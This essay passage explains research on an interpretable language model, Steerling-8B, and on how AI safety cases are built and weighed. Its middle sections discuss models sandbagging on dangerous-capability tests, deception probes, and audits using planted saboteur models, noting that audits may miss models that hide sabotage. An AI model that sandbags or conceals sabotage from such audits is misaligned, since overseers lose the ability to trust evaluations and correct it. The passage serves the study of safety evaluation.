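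*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs that is designed to be inherently interpretable. Just before the model scores the possible words, its activations pass through a layer of concepts, many of them named. The names come from a library of over 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs compiled from millions of documents. Each concept adds to or subtracts from a word's score, and the contributions sum exactly to the total. Users can change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept.

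The company compared models with and without this layer over a thousandfold range of computation and found that the layer lowers performance slightly, by an amount that doesn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developers' own results, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger than Steerling-8B.

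The exact sum is a form of attribution completeness and has the same limits. An ordinary transformer calculates how active each concept is, so the sum shows which concepts favoured a word, but not how the transformer calculated their activity. Part of the prediction comes from a remainder that has no named concepts. An automatic program labelled the training text, so a concept's name may not match what the model uses it for. Steerling-8B's explanations therefore need some of the same tests as heuristic explanations.

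### What a safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Evidence can't support a claim by itself, so a safety case must also argue why the evidence supports the claim. The paper criticises one AI safety case for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument linking the two.

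Suppose a developer claims that a model did not sandbag on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the evidence is that a deception probe detected nothing. The argument would have to establish at least that:

- the probe catches most sandbagging models in blind tests
- those models resemble this one in the ways that affect the probe
- nothing in this model's style of writing disrupts the probe
- the developer will release the same version that it examined.

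A defeater is a doubt that would undermine one of these steps. If the model often used double negatives, that would be a defeater for the third step, given what happened in the sandbagging audit.

Small doubts add up quickly when an argument has several parts that must all hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about cyber misuse with seven such parts. If the parts are independent, 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each, the overall figure would be only about 70 per cent. Several different arguments for the same claim could raise the overall confidence.

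Interpretability findings are more useful for challenging a safety case than for supporting one. A feature that suggests a hidden motive gives the developer something specific to investigate, and even a 15 per cent chance that the motive is real may justify a delay. Finding no such feature supports the case only if every step of the argument holds.

Anthropic already uses its audits in this way, citing them in a report on sabotage risk as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage the company. Treutlein and colleagues planted their saboteurs to test whether the audits are reliable enough for this use. Their result supports relying on the audits to catch models that sabotage openly, but leaves it largely untested whether they catch models that hide what they are doing.

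Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests of the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the case for its safety.

A safety case can also look convincing even though nobody involved understands the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes this as a growing danger because developers work under time pressure and use AI to write documents. The same applies to system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. The paper proposes that the people who decide on a release state how well they understand the system, the safety argument and the decision itself, and explain why that is enough. They would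 also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

Under this proposal, a safety argument may use simplifications if someone shows they are true enough for the decision. For example, an account of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small might be true enough for choosing which components to study next, but not for claiming that disabling the circuit removes the behaviour. The researchers applied their method to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They also designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands enough, but have not yet tried them on anyone.
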